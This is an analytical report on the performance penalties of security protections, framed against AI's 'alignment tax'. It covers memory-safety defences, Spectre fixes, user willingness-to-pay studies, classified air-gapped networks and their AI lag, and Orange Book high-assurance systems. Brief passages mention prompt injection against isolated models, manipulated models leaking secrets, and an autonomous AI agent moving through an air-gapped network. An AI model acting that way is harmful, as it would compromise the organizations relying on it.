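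Address randomization comes closest to a controlled comparison, because the same suppliers adopted one part of the technique and rejected another that slowed programs more. Randomization puts code and data in unpredictable places, so that an attacker who has taken over a pointer doesn't know where to aim it. In 2013 most versions of Linux randomized the position of shared libraries, which barely slowed programs, but left the main program at a fixed address, because moving it would have slowed programs on 32-bit machines by about 10 percent. The benefit on those machines was also in doubt, since 32-bit addresses leave so few possible positions that an attacker can try them all.

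The 10 percent figure is therefore an observed pattern that nobody has tested as a law. A test would have to vary the overhead of one protection while keeping its benefits and compatibility the same. The pattern agrees with Jan Leike's guess that a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive for a company selling access to a language model. In both markets, customers notice speed immediately but may never notice the protection.

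The suppliers refused large overheads even though attackers could defeat every protection then in general use. Contestants broke into Google's Chrome browser four times at hacking contests in 2012. Programmers did accept large overheads in testing, where only they had to wait. Two of their most widely used tools for finding memory errors were AddressSanitizer, which slows a program by 73 percent, and Valgrind's Memcheck, which makes it about ten times slower. Leike similarly expects an AI laboratory to accept a far larger tax on its internal research than on its products.

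### Protections that became cheap

Control-flow integrity, once unused, is now part of some of the world's most common software. The compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, works out which functions each indirect call could legitimately reach. It then inserts a check before the call that stops the program if the destination isn't one of them. The original version slowed programs by 16 percent on average. *How to Secure Existing C and C++ Software without Memory Safety* (Erlingsson, 2025) reports that Windows 10, Android and Chrome all enforce some form of it, using faster checks.

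Erlingsson, who helped invent the technique, recommends combining it with three others: keeping the record of function calls out of an attacker's reach, dividing memory into many separate regions, and scrambling pointers so that attackers can't forge them. Erlingsson says all four have low overhead, and all are in large-scale production use somewhere. Yet their use is still "the exception, not the rule" because setting them up takes security expertise that most developers lack, not because they exceed a limit on overhead.

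Houy, Kreyssig and colleagues describe the same unevenness in *SoK: A Practical Guideline and Taxonomy to LLVM's Control Flow Integrity* (2025). Android and Windows have integrated control-flow integrity successfully, while Linux has struggled to adopt it widely. One obstacle is that the checks can stop a harmless program because its older code breaks the rules. Houy and colleagues rebuilt four programs with known vulnerabilities, using seven variants of the protection on each. None of the programs supported it by default. The protection blocked the attacks on the administrator tool sudo and the speech synthesizer eSpeak NG, but failed against those on the other two programs. In one of these, the video tool Bento4, it raised an alarm over old code unrelated to the vulnerability. Developers therefore have to weigh partial protection against the work of repairing such code, and may decide not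 to enable it even if the runtime overhead is negligible.

The overhead of memory-safety checks can now be small. Google added checks to its C++ standard library, the ready-made components that most C++ programs use, so that a program stops when it reaches outside a component's memory. *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (Rebert, Shavrick and Yasuda, 2024) reports an average performance impact of 0.30 percent across Google's services. Out-of-bounds errors of this general kind accounted for 40 percent of the memory-safety exploits Google had seen attackers use over the previous decade.

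Even 0.3 percent is a lot of computing for a company of Google's size. In a fleet of a million servers, it would equal 3,000 machines. Yasuda (2025) puts Google's C++ code at around a billion lines and its production services at around 100,000. Google describes the deployment as a substantial commitment of computing resources, and the rollout took more than a year from the first tests.

Besides improving security, the checks uncovered hundreds of bugs in Google's code and tests during the trial period alone. Dionne, Rebert and colleagues (2025) point out in *Practical Security in Production* that memory errors also make software unreliable and are notoriously expensive to track down. If the engineers' time saved was worth more than the extra computing cost, Google's performance penalty was negative, like the alignment tax on InstructGPT.

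Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes a memory protection that took half a decade to build and comes with every iPhone 17 and iPhone Air. The phone attaches a secret tag to each piece of memory and allows access only through a pointer with the matching tag. Neighbouring pieces have different tags, so the phone blocks a pointer that runs past the end of its data into the next piece. The phone also changes the tag when a program reuses the memory, so pointers left over from the previous use stop working.

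Apple rejected a less demanding mode of the underlying technology, which reports a wrong tag slightly late, because the delay gives an attacker time to act. Checking every access immediately puts a much heavier load on the hardware. Apple reduced that load by having software separate different types of data first, and using tags only for the smaller pieces that this separation couldn't protect. It also gave up processor area, processor speed and memory, committing more chip resources to security than ever before. Apple calls the resulting performance impact "minimal" but gives no percentage, and its account is also a product announcement, so the claim deserves some caution.

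The protection is aimed mainly at commercial spyware, which costs millions of dollars to develop and targets very few people. Apple nevertheless switched it on for everyone and has since extended it to Macs and other devices with its M5 processors. Google had earlier offered memory tagging on Android only to people who joined a programme for users at high risk. That approach confines the slowdown to those most likely to benefit but leaves out anyone who doesn't know they are a target.

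None of these cases shows a supplier accepting a large runtime overhead on its customers' behalf. In terms of the inequality *t* ≤ *w*, engineers lowered *t* until it fell below *w*, which may not have changed. The cases do show that a limit on runtime overhead isn't a limit on the whole performance penalty. Apple was willing to spend years on engineering and give up part of every chip, neither of which its customers would experience as a slower phone.

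### Spectre and Meltdown

In 2018 researchers published Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that exploit the processor itself, and the industry had to consider a protection whose slowdown it had not had time to reduce. To save time, a modern processor predicts which instructions a program will need and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but the discarded work leaves traces in the cache, a small and very fast memory. An attacker's program can detect these traces by timing its own memory reads and use them to reconstruct secret data. In a Meltdown attack, the program briefly computes on data it should not be able to access, such as data belonging to the kernel, the core of the operating system. In a Spectre attack, the attacker manipulates the predictions so that another program leaks its secrets.

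The fixes sacrifice some of the speed that this prediction provides, or add work when a program calls the kernel. The slowdown depends heavily on the task. In *The Performance Cost of Software-based Security Mitigations*, Bowen and Lupo (2020) ran dozens of tests on Ubuntu virtual machines. The fixes made a negligible difference for some tasks and a difference of up to 200 percent for others. Tom's Hardware's *Disabling Intel Graphics Security Mitigations boosts compute performance* reports a performance penalty of up to 35 percent on Intel processors from the fixes for one version of Spectre.

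Suppliers shipped many of these fixes switched on, so the 10 percent pattern has exceptions, at least for the tasks that slowed down most. One likely reason, for Spectre, is that it affected both Intel and AMD processors, so fewer rivals could gain by doing nothing. Another is that the attacks were public, and a supplier that left its products unprotected would have had to explain why. However, Ubuntu left the fix for a related flaw, Speculative Store Bypass, switched off by default because Intel recommended it only for software that relies on a programming language to keep untrusted code contained.

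Oak Ridge National Laboratory, an American government research centre, had to decide whether to patch its supercomputers against Spectre and Meltdown before it knew how much the patches would slow them down. Early reports put the slowdown at anything from a few percent to nearly 50 percent, depending on the application. The laboratory considered the risk serious enough to install the patches as soon as the manufacturer, Cray, released them, which in some cases limited testing beforehand. *Are we witnessing the spectre of an HPC meltdown?* (Vergara Larrea et al., 2018) compared the performance of scientific applications and benchmarks before and after patching on four systems: Titan, Eos, Cumulus and Percival.

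The patches had little overall effect on performance, and some programs ran faster because the patches came with improved processor firmware. Oak Ridge National Laboratory explains that the heaviest losses were expected in programs that constantly call on the operating system, for example to read and write files, and that scientific computing was fairly immune. The laboratory's haste suggests it would have accepted some loss. But because the loss was so small, its decision to keep the patches doesn't show whether it would have accepted a 30 percent penalty.

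Where the penalty is larger, the sensible choice depends on who can run code on the machine. SUSE, a Linux supplier, says customers of its storage product may switch off the Spectre and Meltdown fixes on machines that only store data or pass it to other computers on the network, provided that nothing else runs there and the customer's security team agrees. It says they should normally keep the fixes on for public-facing gateways and for administrative machines that ordinary users can log in to. Storage machines may also need the fixes if customers can load their own code onto them. If there is any doubt about a machine, SUSE advises leaving the fixes on.

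An organization that follows this advice will protect some machines and not others, even though its attitude to security is the same for all of them. An attacker must get a program onto a machine before using Spectre or Meltdown against it. That is unlikely on an isolated storage machine, so the fix prevents little harm there and may not be worth even a small slowdown.

Canonical and Intel reasoned similarly in 2025, when they agreed to drop a Spectre protection from Ubuntu to gain up to 20 percent more speed. The protection was in the software that runs general computations on Intel graphics chips through the OpenCL and Level Zero interfaces, so ordinary games would probably gain nothing. Canonical's developers, quoted by Schneier on Security, said the kernel already had a defence against Spectre, so the extra layer no longer added enough security to justify the slowdown. Anyone building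 the software for a modified kernel without that defence would see a warning.

According to the proposal, as quoted by Fudzilla, both companies' security teams had approved the change and there were "no known exploits". Intel's published version already left the protection out. Canonical conceded that removing it might allow attacks nobody had thought of. The lack of known exploits also supports the change less than it seems to, because attackers had little reason to develop one while the protection was in place. The security writer Bruce Schneier still agreed with the decision, because Spectre attacks are hard to carry out and there are much easier ways to break into a computer.

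Both companies thought the layer, which had a 20 percent overhead, was redundant. Its removal resembles the 10 percent pattern, but it doesn't show that they would refuse the same overhead for a protection they needed.

### The price of a slower computer

Suppliers often justify weak protection by saying customers won't tolerate a slowdown. *How Much is Performance Worth to Users?* (Hastings, Chilton and Sethumadhavan, 2022) tested how much people mind by offering them money to accept a slower computer. The study used three methods and recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

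In the daily-payment experiment, participants installed a program on their main computer that offered them a fixed sum to run the machine at 10, 20 or 30 percent below full speed for 24 hours. If they accepted, the program capped the processor's speed and made the same offer the next day. The offers continued for up to a week, or two weeks for the 30 percent slowdown. The sum varied between participants, from nothing to $9 a day, so Hastings and colleagues could estimate the sum at which a typical participant became more likely to accept than refuse. Each level of slowdown had between 26 and 30 participants.

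The simulation study took about half an hour. Participants did three similar sets of everyday tasks, such as finding a picture online and adding it to a document, while the program secretly slowed the computer during the second or third set. They were then told about the slowdown and asked for the lowest payment they would accept to have the computer that slow permanently. Nobody's computer stayed slow. Between 12 and 20 people took part at each level of slowdown.

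The third method was a plain survey of 306 people, who put a price on the same losses without experiencing them.

| Loss of speed | Daily-payment experiment | Simulation study, permanent loss | Survey, per day | Survey, permanent loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2.27 | $127 | $11.32 | $499 |
| 20% | $4.07 | $169 | $25.26 | $1,214 |
| 30% | $4.43 | $823 | $27.32 | $3,723 |

People who only imagined the slowdown wanted to be paid four to seven times as much as those who experienced it. In the simulation study, only about a fifth of participants could tell which set of tasks had been slow. In the daily-payment experiment, all but one of the people who accepted the first offer kept accepting it until the end. Hastings and colleagues infer that much of the resistance to slower computers is psychological, and that suppliers may be withholding protections their customers would tolerate.

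The two methods that involved real slowdowns don't agree well. At $2.27 a day, the $127 for a permanent 10 percent slowdown would cover only 56 days. This difference can change whether a protection seems worthwhile. Hastings and colleagues give the example of ransomware that costs the average user $1,000 a year, or $2,000 over a computer's two-year life. A defence with a 30 percent overhead would cost that user more than $3,200 at the daily price but $823 at the simulation study's price, so it would be worth having only at the second price. A defence with a 10 percent overhead would be worth having at either price, about $1,657 or $127.

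The samples were small, and everyone used Windows 10. The steep rise from $169 to $823 may be partly because only 12 people set the lower figure. A second group, recruited at the researchers' university, wanted a median of $1,004 for the 30 percent loss, which is of the same order. The simulation study also used everyday tasks that need little processing power, and someone editing video might have noticed the slowdown and asked for more money.

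These prices measure the burden of a penalty, not willingness to pay for security, because the participants received money and no protection. Hastings and colleagues argue that most buyers couldn't judge the protection. A customer who has never heard of Spectre can easily compare two processors' speeds but can't tell which one resists the attack. Sellers then can't charge more for the safer processor, and have little reason to make it if it is slower. This plausibly explains the 10 percent pattern, which would then reflect what customers can see more than how much they care about security.

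If a supplier refuses to ship a protection with a 10 percent overhead because its customers would revolt, the experiment gives organizations some reason to doubt that they would. This finding doesn't extend to organizations that buy computing in bulk. A laptop often has speed to spare, so a slowdown irritates its owner, but a company whose servers are fully occupied has to replace the lost capacity. If it rents a server for $10 a day, a 10 percent overhead costs it $1 a day, less than half of what the laptop owners wanted. If its computing bill is $100 million a year, the same overhead costs $10 million, which somebody has to justify in the budget.

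An organization also has specialists who can estimate the threat, and it may be protecting other people's data as well as its own. Its managers can impose a slowdown on employees without feeling it themselves, whereas participants in the experiment lived with their own choices. Hastings and colleagues say the experiments still need to be run on servers, where buyers know more about what they are getting.

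## Air-gapped and classified computing

It is hard to tell whether governments freely choose the large penalty of classified computing, because the officials who write the rules seldom have to wait for the machines, and nobody has reliable accounts of what it costs. It looks like a free choice because governments could buy faster and more capable commercial computing, and their own taxpayers bear the loss when they don't.

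### How a classified network works

The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the US National Archives, oversees classification for the president. Its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) defines three levels by the harm to national security that a leak could reasonably be expected to cause: damage for confidential information, serious damage for secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for top secret. According to ISOO's *2017 Report to the President*, there are two levels in practice, because agencies maintain only two sets of standards, each covering computer security, staff clearance and physical protection.

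Secret and top-secret networks each have their own computers and servers, so an analyst who also needs the internet may have three machines on one desk. Agencies duplicate the hardware because they don't trust a single computer to keep classification levels separate, and the market for machines designed to separate them largely failed. Staff work on the most sensitive intelligence in secure rooms, which must be built to resist eavesdropping, and they may not bring their phones inside. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) proposes similar rooms and isolation for AI developers. Everyone with access needs a clearance, including the technicians who maintain the machines. The Information Security Oversight Office found that in 2017 the backlog of clearance investigations was so long that contractors struggled to meet the terms of classified contracts.

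Classified networks aren't always strictly air-gapped. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (2026) reserves the term for systems with no physical connection to outside networks, where people carry all data across by hand. That definition excludes a network with a data diode, a permanent link that lets data flow in only one direction. Many classified networks have similar controlled gateways, but officials and suppliers often still call these networks air-gapped.

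*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that classified networks have more protections against data moving out to a less secret network than against data moving in. This suits an organization that mainly fears leaks, but it leaves weaker protection against malicious programs, which travel inwards as software updates do.

### One update crosses the gap

An ordinary office computer can install a software update within hours of its release. On an isolated network the same update goes through roughly these steps, though the details vary between agencies:

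| Step | What happens | Where time and money go |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | An administrator downloads the update on an internet-connected machine and checks the supplier's digital signature | Staff time and a separate machine |
| Inspection | Specialists scan the update for malicious code and try it on a copy of the isolated system | Duplicate equipment and days or weeks of testing |
| Approval | An official reviews the evidence and accepts the remaining risk | Paperwork and waiting |
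| Transfer | A cleared employee copies the update to a disc or drive, records the transfer and carries it across | Cleared staff and controlled storage media |
| Activation | Administrators verify the copy, install it and repeat the work on any other isolated network | Repeated labour and interruptions to service |

Suppose a supplier releases an update every 30 days and each one takes 21 days to reach the isolated network. The network lacks the newest version for 21 of every 30 days. If the supplier moves to weekly releases and the transfer still takes 21 days, the network is always three versions behind. The performance penalty from the same transfer procedure therefore grows as the software improves faster.

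A late security fix matters less on an air-gapped network than on an ordinary one, because an attacker must first get inside. SUSE used similar reasoning when it let customers leave the Spectre fixes off isolated storage machines. Isolation does not make up for delays in updates that improve the software's capabilities.

Some of the delay comes from missing equipment rather than from isolation itself. When several agencies had to approve the release of an old document, many of their review offices had no secure way to send it electronically, so they copied it and sent it by mail or courier, according to ISOO's *2018 Report to the President*.

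### What classification costs

The last full official estimate is for fiscal year 2017, when the US government spent $18.39 billion on classification and its contractors spent another $1.49 billion. The government's share was about half of one percent of the roughly $4 trillion it spent that year. ISOO divided it as follows:

| Category | Cost in 2017 | Change from 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting and maintaining classified computer systems | $6.59 billion | +4% |
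| Security management, oversight and planning | $5.45 billion | +28% |
| Physical security | $2.63 billion | +8% |
| Personnel security, including clearances | $2.14 billion | −10% |
| Education and training | $0.84 billion | +14% |
| Everything else | $0.75 billion | Mixed |

These figures don't measure the cost of isolation. The largest category includes maintenance, some of which any network would need. The physical security budget covers paper as well as computers, and it doesn't show the cost of a single secure room. The total also leaves out the largest hidden items, such as the hours staff lose to slow systems and the work they can't do at all.

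Spending seems to have risen quickly. The Federation of American Scientists (2009) put the combined total for government and industry at $9.85 billion in 2008, which is about half the 2017 figure. FCW's *Why it's time for a major tech overhaul of the classification system* (2018) reports that the government's costs almost doubled after 2009. Part of the increase may reflect inflation and changes in coverage, since six intelligence agencies kept their estimates secret in 2009.

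The totals are also weak evidence of willingness to pay, because nobody chose to spend those amounts. Agencies' budget requests had no separate line for classification, so the $18.39 billion was the sum of many smaller decisions, which ISOO added up afterwards. ISOO's director called the cost of the outdated system "prohibitive" and asked the White House budget office to consider adding such a line.

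Some of the money goes to protecting information that no longer needs protection. In 2017 an appeals panel released more text from 93 percent of the documents it ruled on. People had chosen to appeal those documents, so the rate for all classified material is probably lower. But ISOO also found that ordinary reviewers were correctly following guidance that was too cautious.

The following year's report contained no cost figures (Unredacted, *ISOO's FY2018 Classification Report to the President*, 2019). ISOO's director had concluded that the office needed more uniform and accurate ways to collect data. A federal rule still requires agencies to submit cost estimates (eCFR, *Agency annual reporting requirements*), but the results are erratic. Agencies reported spending $1.5 billion on clearance investigations in 2021, $714 million in 2022, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024.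 ISOO couldn't tell whether spending had changed that much or agencies had counted it differently.

Agencies have tried to reduce the penalty by hiring commercial cloud companies to build isolated copies of their data centres. In 2013 the CIA signed a ten-year contract with Amazon, reportedly worth $600 million. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for a cloud programme covering unclassified, secret and top-secret work, on which it may spend up to $9 billion. Neither figure can be compared directly with commercial prices, and the Pentagon's is a maximum for a mix of services that it hasn't fixed in advance.

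The isolated copies also lack some of the originals' features. In Federal News Network's *Securing AI in federal and defense missions*, Ron Wilcom, who works for a government contractor, describes a "parity gap" in which commercial data centres receive new AI services, and the security improvements that come with them, much earlier than air-gapped ones. Until the services arrive, agencies may have to use older tools or improvise.

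### AI arrives late

The delay between a product's commercial release and its arrival on classified systems is unusually easy to see with AI, because companies announce when each model goes on sale. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Microsoft put it on an isolated top-secret cloud about 14 months later, in May 2024, but it still needed accreditation before intelligence agencies could use it. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and the software company Palantir offered it on a system approved for secret data about five months later, in November. The two cases involve different suppliers and levels of secrecy, so they don't establish that the process became faster.

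Dates for 2026 are clearer for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified platform. In June, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to arrive there in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). It arrived on 31 August after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). ChatGPT and xAI's Grok gave 3 million military and civilian workers alternatives to Google's Gemini (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*).

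More secret systems don't always wait longer for new AI models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, said that work on Maven, a military data system, had left Anthropic's models "months ago" and that its users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Some of those users may have had OpenAI's models before the 3 million workers on GenAI.mil did, which suggests that the lag depends on a system's priority as well as its secrecy. Michael didn't name the versions, so the lag can't be calculated from his remark.

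The Pentagon also made a sacrifice for control when it moved away from Anthropic. The company wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful purposes". By September 2026 the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work to other suppliers. Michael described the change as an improvement, though an official defending the decision would probably say that. He also said relying on a single model had been a mistake, because the leading supplier can change from month to month.

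*Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026), a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, argues for isolated AI. A cloud supplier can see everything its customers type, and Samsung's confidential source code has already leaked through ChatGPT. An isolated system keeps questions and answers away from the supplier. The report also warns of hidden biases that could influence decisions, and of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model will read.

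Isolation protects less against the other dangers. A biased model is still biased on an isolated network, and a document carried across the gap can contain planted instructions. The gap does make it harder, though, for a manipulated model to send secrets out.

The loss of capability depends on the task and the equipment. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) compares cloud models with models that run on local machines. The best cloud model scored 89 percent at extracting a diagram of causes and effects from text, while the local result was 77 percent. The two were nearly equal at deciding how to handle a request. The test didn't involve a classified network, but it shows what an organization might give up by keeping its data on its own machines.

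*Generative AI for FFRDCs* (2025) describes free software that government-funded research centres can use to run downloadable models on sensitive documents, including on air-gapped networks. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that the leading models depend on large cloud data centres and that local versions scale poorly to small devices, so the models may be unusable in military exercises and operations.

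The largest estimate of the penalty comes from an unnamed official quoted by Vincent. The official pays for Claude at home and says they can do in 20 minutes what would take four hours on government systems, equivalent to a runtime overhead of 1,100 percent. This is one person's impression, and it concerns the unclassified GenAI.mil, so an air gap doesn't explain it. The official blamed missing functions, because GenAI.mil couldn't read their inbox, run agents they had built or connect to other software. A government can therefore impose a large penalty through cautious rules on a network connected to the internet.

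### Rules on paper and habits at work

Agencies do not seem to fully accept the penalty, because inspectors still find many lapses. In 2017, they found marking errors on 641 of the 1,006 classified documents they examined. Two of the four agencies that had full computer-security reviews hadn't finished adding a second login check to their secret networks. When the Information Security Oversight Office returned to six agencies at least two years after inspecting them, they had dealt with only 39 percent of its findings on how they handled classified information. The samples were small, but all of these agencies were officially committed to the rules.

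Senior officials also avoid the slowness of secure systems. In March 2025 several members of the US cabinet discussed imminent air strikes in Yemen on Signal, a commercial messaging app, and accidentally included Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor of *The Atlantic*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth posted when aircraft would take off. The participants had access to secure government systems, but using a phone is quicker than going to a secure room. The administration maintained that the messages weren't classified. In December 2025 the Pentagon's inspector general concluded that Hegseth had broken department rules by using a personal phone and an unapproved app, and described the episode as part of a wider problem in the department.

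Such shortcuts can be rational for the person who takes them. Suppose an unapproved app saves an official an hour, worth $100, but carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a leak that would do $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10,000, so the government should forbid the app. But if a leak would cost the official $1 million in lost earnings and legal fees, the official's expected loss is only $10, which is less than the hour is worth. Most of the harm is an externality, as it was for the software company whose customers would suffer from an attack.

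A security office can also err in the opposite direction, by being too strict, because it takes the blame for a leak but doesn't lose the hours that its rules take up. If the chance of a leak in the example were 1 in a billion, the expected damage would be $1 and the government should allow the app, but the security office would have little reason to approve it. An agency's formal rules may therefore impose a larger performance penalty than its staff would accept, and a larger one than the protection is worth.

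Even the bodies that make the security rules have begun to object to them, and have proposed changes that would make protection less burdensome without abandoning it. In an October 2026 memo, the Pentagon blamed outdated classification procedures for "dysfunction" and called them "endangering" to its mission (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). It responded by having AI help manage classification. An intelligence bill in Congress included a section on speeding up the review of AI for deployment (U.S. Congress, 2025).

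### When the gap fails

In 2008 someone plugged an infected flash drive into an American military laptop in the Middle East. William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defense, disclosed in *Foreign Affairs* in 2010 that the malicious program had spread undetected through both classified and unclassified networks. The Pentagon accepted a greater performance penalty after the breach, banning removable drives in November 2008 even though some units relied on them to move data between isolated machines. It eased the ban about 15 months later, in February 2010.

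An air gap also does little against people who are already inside. Anand Kashyap, in a commentary for Federal News Network, gives the example of an administrator who logs in at the console and reads the data an AI model is processing. A thief with the administrator's password could do the same. Kashyap runs a security company and recommends specialized hardware as a remedy, but the weakness exists regardless of his commercial interest. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* also warns that the air-gapped networks for nuclear weapons aren't immune to cyberattack.

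AI could weaken one of an air gap's remaining advantages. Malicious software on an isolated network normally can't receive instructions from its makers. According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, an autonomous AI agent might find its way around the network without instructions, though getting the agent inside would be hard, and it might need so much computing power that defenders would notice it.

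### The breaches that didn't happen

Budgets show what agencies spend on protection but not the losses it prevents. At the 2017 rate, the American system would pay for itself if it prevented one loss of about $184 billion every ten years. Nobody can observe how many such losses would have occurred without it, or put a reliable price on a betrayed agent or a compromised war plan. Gordon and Loeb's 37 percent rule doesn't help here either, because it doesn't cover national assets. The Federation of American Scientists examined ISOO's figures for 2007 and noted that the office offered no opinion on whether $9.91 billion was too much or too little.

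Occasionally an attack allows a comparison between classified and unclassified systems. In November 2026 hackers broke into an unclassified system used by the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes a source who said classified systems were unaffected. Isolation may have stopped the attackers, or they may never have tried to reach the classified systems. Agencies also can't count the intrusions they have failed to detect, so even their secret records wouldn't fully show how well the protection works.

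## Formally verified and high-assurance systems

The US military used separate networks for secret and unclassified data, but it would have preferred a single computer that could hold both and show each user only the data they were authorized to see. From the late 1960s it paid for research on such machines, and it later published a grading scheme to persuade commercial suppliers to build them. Some suppliers did, but few agencies bought the machines.

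These machines were high-assurance systems, meaning their makers supplied unusually strong evidence that the systems were secure. The strongest evidence is formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a system meets its specification.

### One machine for several levels of secrecy

Early computers ran one person's job at a time, and agencies that handled secrets kept the computers in locked vaults. Time-sharing then let many people at separate terminals use the same machine at once. The Air Force's Military Airlift Command mostly moved unclassified cargo and passengers, but some of its missions were classified. It wanted to plan both kinds on the same mainframes, although some users had no security clearance.

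The first estimates put the cost of protection low. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) quotes Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA), who told a 1967 conference that a properly designed operating system would cost "probably not more than 10 percent" more than a minimally acceptable one. In 1972 a panel led by the consultant James Anderson estimated that the Air Force was losing $100 million a year because no computer could safely handle several levels of secrecy at once. The panel proposed an $8 million research programme, which would have cost less than a month of those losses, excluding the price of new machines.

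The panel's solution was a security kernel, a small core of the operating system that checks every attempt by a program to access data. The kernel enforces two rules. Users can't read anything above their clearance, and a program that handles secret data can't write to a file that less trusted people can read. Without the second rule, a cleared user might unknowingly run a malicious program that copies secrets into an unclassified file.

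At first the government paid contractors to build prototypes. Lipner, in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, dates a change of strategy to the late 1970s, when the Pentagon decided to publish security criteria and evaluate the products that commercial suppliers chose to submit. The criteria appeared in August 1983 and took their nickname, the Orange Book, from the colour of the cover. Adding up Lipner's yearly figures gives the number of evaluations that suppliers completed in each class from 1984 to 1998:

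| Class | Main requirement | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| D | None | – |
| C1 | Users can restrict access to their own files | 1 |
| C2 | Individual logins, records of who did what, and no leftover data in reused storage | 32 |
| B1 | Secrecy labels on data, and rules that users can't override | 28 |
| B2 | A more carefully structured design, with stronger evidence | 6 |
| B3 | A security core simple enough to analyse and test thoroughly | 5 |
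| A1 | A formally verified design | 4 |

The Orange Book assumed that suppliers would start at C2, add labels to reach B1, and then build systems for the higher classes as demand grew. Staff at the NSA's evaluation centre called B1 "training wheels". But only 15 of the 76 evaluations were at B2 or above, and some of those were repeat evaluations of the same product. Smith (2013), in *TCSEC*, tracked products under the Orange Book and its successors from 1984 to 2006 and found that very few ever changed level.

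### IBM and the leftover data

IBM was one of the first suppliers to be surprised by an evaluation, because of a single requirement of class C2. A deleted file's data usually stays on the disk until something overwrites it, so the next person to receive that space might be able to read it. A C2 system had to prevent this, for example by erasing the space first, which takes time.

A draft of the Orange Book had named RACF, IBM's access-control product for mainframes, as a likely C2 system, but in 1984 RACF received only C1. According to Lipner, discussion at the time centred on its lack of protection against leftover data, and IBM's engineers thought adding this protection would slow the system too much. A competing product for the same mainframes, ACF2, included the protection and reached C2 at about the same time.

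IBM's refusal resembles the resistance to runtime overhead in commercial software, but nobody recorded how large the overhead was. The slowdown didn't deter every supplier in that market, perhaps because IBM had overestimated it, ACF2 used a more efficient method, or ACF2's makers cared more about the grade.

Suppliers also had to pay for the evaluation itself. The Orange Book required little documentation at C2 and B1, but by the mid-1980s evaluators were insisting on detailed design documents because they couldn't otherwise understand the products. Suppliers hired people to write these documents, although their own programmers didn't use them. One evaluator wrote in 1988 that "security relevant" meant anything the evaluators felt might be relevant. A supplier therefore couldn't know how large the penalty would be when deciding whether to accept it.

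### The retreat to C2

By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and SCOMP, had completed evaluations at B2 or above. The NSA's evaluation centre had by then adopted a more modest slogan, "C2 by '92". A 1987 policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, and evaluations increased from four in 1990 to 17 in 1994. Most suppliers had their standard operating systems evaluated, so government buyers could hardly avoid C2. This shows that suppliers could meet a modest requirement when a large customer insisted on it. Lipner considers it an open question whether they would have added the same features anyway.

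Systems in the higher classes also had a usability problem that more spending could not fix. The Naval Research Laboratory found a system built on the two secrecy rules almost unusable for military email. If an officer reads a secret message and then tries to answer an unclassified one from the same program, the second rule prevents the program from writing the answer, because it might contain something from the secret message. Designers could exempt certain programs from the rule, but each exemption weakened the guarantee that justified the system.

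Lipner concludes that neither commercial nor government customers valued the specific changes that the Orange Book required, and that the government was too small a market to make suppliers redesign their products. The Common Criteria, an international scheme that grades assurance from EAL1 to EAL7, replaced the Orange Book at the end of the 1990s. Smith's sample of products reviewed in security magazines in 2003 and 2004 suggests that suppliers had submitted only 3 to 6 percent of them for evaluation. By then, independent researchers had shown that evaluated products resisted attack no better than others. Most of those evaluated products had low or middling grades, so this is weak evidence about A1 systems, but it gave buyers good reason to doubt that a certificate was worth its price. In 2014 the American scheme stopped doing broad evaluations of operating systems because the security benefit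 didn't justify the cost.

### The VAX security kernel

The VAX security kernel should have been the best test of demand for A1, because Digital Equipment Corporation designed it to run software its customers already had. The kernel divided a Digital VAX computer into several virtual machines, each of which behaved like a separate computer. Each virtual machine ran one of the company's existing operating systems, VMS or ULTRIX-32, and could hold data at a different level of secrecy. Users could therefore keep familiar programs while the kernel controlled which disks each virtual machine could access.

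Digital's VAX security kernel applied secrecy rules to whole virtual machines and virtual disks rather than to individual files. Digital had to verify only the kernel, which was far smaller than the operating systems running on it. If an attacker took over one copy of VMS, the kernel would still keep that copy from reaching data at other secrecy levels. Digital had to modify the processor's built-in instructions because the standard VAX couldn't be divided into virtual machines.

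The developers moved all their own software work onto the kernel. On a typical day, about 40 engineers and managers shared one VAX 8800 to edit text, compile programs and build new versions of the system. The kernel was therefore fast enough for demanding everyday work, although its developers were probably more patient with it than a paying customer would have been.

Digital cancelled the project in 1990. Lipner, who had worked on it, attributes the cancellation to an insufficient market, although the kernel's builders had reported that many customers were interested. Both can be true, since an organization can express interest without committing any money. A high-assurance product also has a large fixed cost that its buyers must share. If the proof and evaluation cost $50 million (an invented figure), 5,000 buyers would each have to pay $10,000, but 100 buyers would each have to pay $500,000.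 With only 100 buyers, the product would fail even if each were willing to pay $100,000 for the protection.

The cancellation is therefore good evidence that total demand fell short of what Digital needed, but poor evidence of what any one customer would have paid. IBM made a similar decision about a B2 version of Xenix, an operating system for personal computers, giving the product to a security company instead of continuing to sell it.

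### A product the NSA used but wouldn't pay to repeat

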